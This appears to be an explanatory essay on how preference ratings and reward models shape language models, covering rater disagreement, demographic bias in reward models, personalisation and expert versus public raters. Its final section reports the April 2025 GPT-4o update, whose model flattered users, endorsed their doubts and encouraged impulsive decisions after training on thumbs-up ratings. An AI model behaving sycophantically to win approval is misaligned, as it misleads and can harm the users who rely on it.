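The researchers processed the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained the seven models on each version. According to the paper, keeping disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The label counts in the table are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Treatment of the ratings | Labels available | Change in toxicity score |
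|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average each reply's ratings, rounded to a scale point | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating per reply | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies with unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

The unanimous set did badly, but it was also about a twentieth of the size of the full set. To separate the amount of data from the treatment of disagreement, the fourth row uses individual ratings, like the first row, but only a third as many. That reduction alone cut the effect from 0.242 to 0.146, a larger drop than the gap between keeping every rating and majority voting. So the 53% could come entirely from having more labels.

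Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every one, which doesn't fit easily with the researchers' view that disagreement is a valuable signal. An average hides whether raters disagreed, since ratings of 3 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 1 and 5. But both methods count every rater's answer, whereas a majority vote ignores the outvoted rater. When three raters choose three different points on the scale, a majority vote amounts to picking one of their answers at random. This may be why majority voting barely beat using a single rater. A developer with three raters and a five-point scale therefore shouldn't take majority votes.

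The comparison of rating scales has a similar weakness, because participants used only a five-point scale and the researchers merged or dropped answers to make the shorter ones. Training on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for the three-point version and 0.198 for the two-point version. The two-point version left out every "neutral" rating, so it had less data. The three-point version can also lose training pairs, because replies rated "agree" and "strongly agree" become tied. The experiment shows that discarding distinctions raters have made is wasteful, but not how they would have answered a question with only two options.

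In the last comparison, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO lowered it by 0.020. Both used equally large datasets covering toxicity and emotional awareness, so data quantity can't explain the difference. In GRPO, the language model writes several replies to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the average for that prompt. Participants had rated only existing replies, so the method depends on how well the researchers extended those ratings to the new replies. GRPO's poor result may be due more to that step than to reinforcement learning itself.

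In this experiment, training on labels for one question also improved results on the other. Toxicity labels alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, not significantly less than the 0.083 from emotional awareness labels. Emotional awareness labels lowered toxicity by about 0.146, much less than the 0.243 from toxicity labels. Compared with toxicity labels alone, mixing the two kinds reduced toxicity by a third less and did not measurably improve emotional awareness.

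### Whose opinions reward models favour

Developers often use reward models that someone else trained, without knowing who the raters were. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with answers to American opinion surveys. The surveys covered 493 multiple-choice questions and 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer and converted the scores into shares:

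share of answer c = exp(r_c) / (sum of exp(r) over all answers)

Elle then measured how far these shares were from a group's actual answers. For ordered answers, the distance is the amount of opinion that would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. The alignment score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the largest possible distance, so a score of 1 is a perfect match.

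The seven models differed widely in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. They tended to match groups with more extreme political views less closely. Elle is concerned that if most reward models favour the same groups, language models trained with them will too.

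The measure itself may produce part of this pattern. Suppose a reward model gives three ordered answers the same score, so each has a share of one third. A divided group that splits 20, 30 and 50% gets an alignment score of 0.85, while a more united group that splits 80, 15 and 5% gets 0.63. The reward model appears better aligned with the divided group even though it scores every answer equally. Any reward model that gives the answers similar scores will tend to get higher alignment scores with divided groups than with united ones, and people with extreme views may well be more united. Comparing only each reward model's highest-scoring answer with each group's most popular answer would avoid this problem.

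Elle also tested whether a prompt could correct the mismatch. One version described the target group in a short biography, another told the reward model to answer as a member of the group, and the third inserted a survey question with the group's answer. None reliably helped. Most reward models matched a group better without these prompts, and the effects were small. Prompting made two of the models more likely to favour stereotyped sentences.

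Elle collected most of the data in 2024, and developers have since adopted generative reward models that reason about instructions before scoring. These models may more closely follow a request to score responses as a particular group would. But when people were asked to predict another group's reactions, their predictions were often little more accurate than their own reactions would have been, so a reward model that follows the request could still misjudge the group's views.

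### A spread, a minimum or a score for each user

Another approach is to have the reward model predict both an average score and a spread for each reply, as Fang and colleagues' model does. A developer can then reward a reply for its average or for a value near the bottom of its range. Suppose the gentle reply to a mourner averages 1.0 with a spread of 1.0, while a plainer reply averages 0.8 with a spread of 0.2. The gentle reply has the higher average, but the plainer reply scores higher at the tenth percentile, which lies 1.28 spreads below the average. It scores 0.54 there, compared with −0.28 for the gentle reply, because fewer people would strongly dislike it.

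Using the lower part of the range improved the replies in their test, but only one reward model, UltraRM, scored them. A higher UltraRM score doesn't show that the replies are better for everyone when people disagree. UltraRM was also one of the seven reward models in Elle's study, and it consistently preferred stereotyped sentences there.

Their accuracy results are also mixed. With training data from MultiPref and one language model's absolute judgements of the replies, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 80.4%, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary reward model. On PPE-P, a test built from human preferences, it was 58.2%, compared with 59.3%. With HelpSteer3 data, accuracy was higher than the ordinary model's on both tests, but by only half a percentage point on PPE-P. None of the comparison models received the extra judgements, so the gains on RewardBench may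 come from a stronger model's judgements. A model that predicted a spread without the extra judgements did about as well as an ordinary reward model.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) trains a separate reward model for each group, then trains one language model to maximise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. Suppose 60% of users value a gentle reply at 1 and a blunt one at 0, and the other 40% value them the opposite way. A model trained to maximise the overall average would always send the gentle reply, so the minority would average 0. A model trained with MaxMin-RLHF would send each reply half the time, so both groups would average 0.5. In the paper's own tests, the method raised win rates over ordinary RLHF by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups.

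The rule ignores a group's size, so the half-and-half mix would be the same if the minority were 1% of users. It also needs scores that developers can compare between groups, which preference data doesn't supply. Adding ten to both of the minority's scores wouldn't change any prediction about its choices, but the majority would then always count as worst off, and the language model would always send the gentle reply. The result therefore depends on how the developer sets each group's zero point. *MPO* (2025) criticises the approach as unstable and expensive to train, partly because it needs several reward models.

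Under the half-and-half mix, each mourner has an even chance of getting the wrong reply. A personalised reward model could do better by learning that Maya wants condolences and Tom doesn't. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a common design. All users share a few basic reward functions, and each user has their own weights:

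score for user u = w_u1 × (function 1) + w_u2 × (function 2) + …

If the first function measured warmth and the second practical detail, Maya might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and Tom the reverse. In practice, the functions are learned in training and may not have such clear meanings. For a new user, the system keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates the weights from a handful of that user's choices. It estimates a range of plausible weights rather than a single set, because so few choices leave a lot of doubt.

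### Users the model has never seen

A personalised model is of little use unless it works for people who weren't in its training data. Several papers from 2026 test this by leaving some people out of training, then giving the model a few of their choices and having it predict their other choices.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a model on half the people in each of two datasets and tests it on the other half. The first dataset, PRISM, has 1,287 usable participants who held about six conversations each. The second contains comparisons of summaries by only 40 people, who labelled about 3,750 pairs each. In the second dataset, the model adapts to each of the 20 new people using 50 of their choices. Because it has more people, PRISM is a better test of whether the method works for people in general, while the summary dataset gives a more precise measure for each person.

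Fifty choices, or the 30 used in another test, are only enough to detect strong tastes. If someone prefers the gentler reply in 18 of 30 comparisons, their long-run rate could plausibly be from about 42% to 78%. The shared functions help because they already capture which tastes tend to go together. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports that 30 choices let its method adapt to new users better than an earlier personalised method did, even when the training data didn't record who had given each label. This would help developers who want to protect raters' privacy, but the tests used simulated control tasks, where preferences are much simpler than taste in conversation.

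*P-GenRM* (2026) comes closer to chatbot use. Its 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked replies for unfamiliar users with short histories more accurately than a general model with 235 billion parameters. However, the "correct" rankings came from three language models, which scored the replies against criteria for each user. The users themselves never judged the replies, so the result shows only that the small model's rankings agreed with the larger models' estimates of what these users would want.

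Personalisation also remains hard for very capable models. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, stayed below 76% accuracy in every subject area. Larger models weren't always better, since a reward model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 20 billion from the same family in all three areas. A model given the right criteria scored almost perfectly, so the errors reflect a failure to work out what each user wants rather than inconsistency in the raters.

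Even a perfect score on such tests would not show whether a user's taste stays the same over time. Training a model on 30 choices that a user made in one afternoon assumes that it does, but participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed many of their choices within three days.

### Experts, the public and the people affected

Most developers still need raters whose labels will shape a model for everyone. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that collecting preferences is like running a survey, so raters should mirror the people who will use the model, whereas Hume would have chosen true judges. They recommend that developers define the population of users, recruit from each part of it in proportion and record raters' backgrounds to correct any imbalance afterwards. The paper cites an analysis which found that the makers of major models almost stopped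 reporting who their raters were after 2022, so outsiders can't check whether those raters mirror the users.

The correction works by weighting. Only 4.2% of Ali's participants were over 60. If 20% of a model's users were over 60, each of these participants' ratings would have to count almost five times. That corrects the group's share of the total, but the tastes of 46 people would then represent a fifth of all users. Weighting also can't correct for any differences between older people who take online surveys and those who don't.

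Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a third group, the people most directly affected by a possible harm. These people may have a stronger moral claim to be heard, and they tend to know more about the harm. For example, if most raters don't notice an antisemitic trope, a representative sample will approve of it by a large majority. Tan and colleagues also mention giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. This protects people from serious harm, but in matters of tone it could let one rater who hates condolences from machines block them for everyone who is grieving.

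There is little direct evidence on which raters produce better models. In the DICES data, the expert label differed from the crowd's majority on a third of conversations, but there was no independent answer to show which was right. Ali and colleagues conclude from their experiments that inclusive methods make models safer and that experts should support public participation rather than replace it. But they never compared expert with public ratings, and the advantage of keeping every rating may come from the amount of data.

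The two sides of the dispute are partly answering different questions. An expert can spot that a reply names the wrong office for registering a death, an error most of the public would miss however many people the developer asked. But an expert who prefers short replies is no better than Tom at judging what mourners find comforting. Recently bereaved people are the obvious raters for that, and a developer would need a varied group of them because they will also disagree with each other.

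### Agreed standards in place of preferences

Tan and colleagues also doubt that developers should be trying to satisfy preferences at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Raters in RLHF usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless. They don't report what they want for themselves.
2. Their choices are therefore evidence about a standard.
3. People's preferences change, conflict from one setting to another and depend on what others around them want, so they can't settle how an assistant should treat someone over months or years.
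4. A model should therefore follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and the people it affects should agree on those standards.

The first premise is true of many written instructions, but probably not of what raters do. Röttger's experiment suggests raters given only a short definition fall back on their own opinions. Tan's view therefore gives developers a reason to write detailed instructions and check that raters follow them.

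Tan and colleagues describe a good assistant as one that doesn't assume it knows what a person wants and leaves hard choices to them. It respects their values, which may conflict with an immediate request, and doesn't help them harm others. For the mourner who says they don't know what to do, such an assistant might offer brief condolences and ask whether they want practical help. Tom might still dislike the condolences, but he would have little reason to complain that the model had ignored what he wanted.

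People may not agree on standards either. Tan and colleagues reply that a developer can ask what people would agree to if they negotiated, and that when a model affects only its own user, people can use different models. They also expect principles to be easier to agree on than a ranking of every outcome. That is probably true, but many people might support "Acknowledge a loss before giving advice" and then disagree once they had to decide how many words of acknowledgement are too many. Whoever predicts what people would agree to could also mistake their own view for everyone's.

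### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what it thought had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May.

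The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI wrote that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.3 lower than a frank one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.2 higher. The frank reply's total is then 0.1 higher. If the developer doubles the weight on the thumbs signal, the flattering reply comes out 0.1 ahead instead. Training can then turn that small difference into a large one, as in the earlier examples.

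A thumbs-up records the user's own reaction to a reply, so no rater has to imagine how a grieving person, for example, would feel. But it records only how the user felt at that moment. Someone who enjoys being told that their plan to quit work is brilliant may think differently a month later. The ratings also come only from users who choose to press a button, and they may not be typical.

Expert and public judgements of the update also differed before its release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the results of standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. Its published rules for model behaviour already prohibited sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it.

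This single case shows that users' approval can contribute to a model that the developer itself considers harmful, and that a trial with users can fail to reveal the problem. It doesn't show how often this happens or how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and suspected that the changes had combined to cause the problem. Its account doesn't describe a version trained without the thumbs signal, so the signal's effect can't be isolated.
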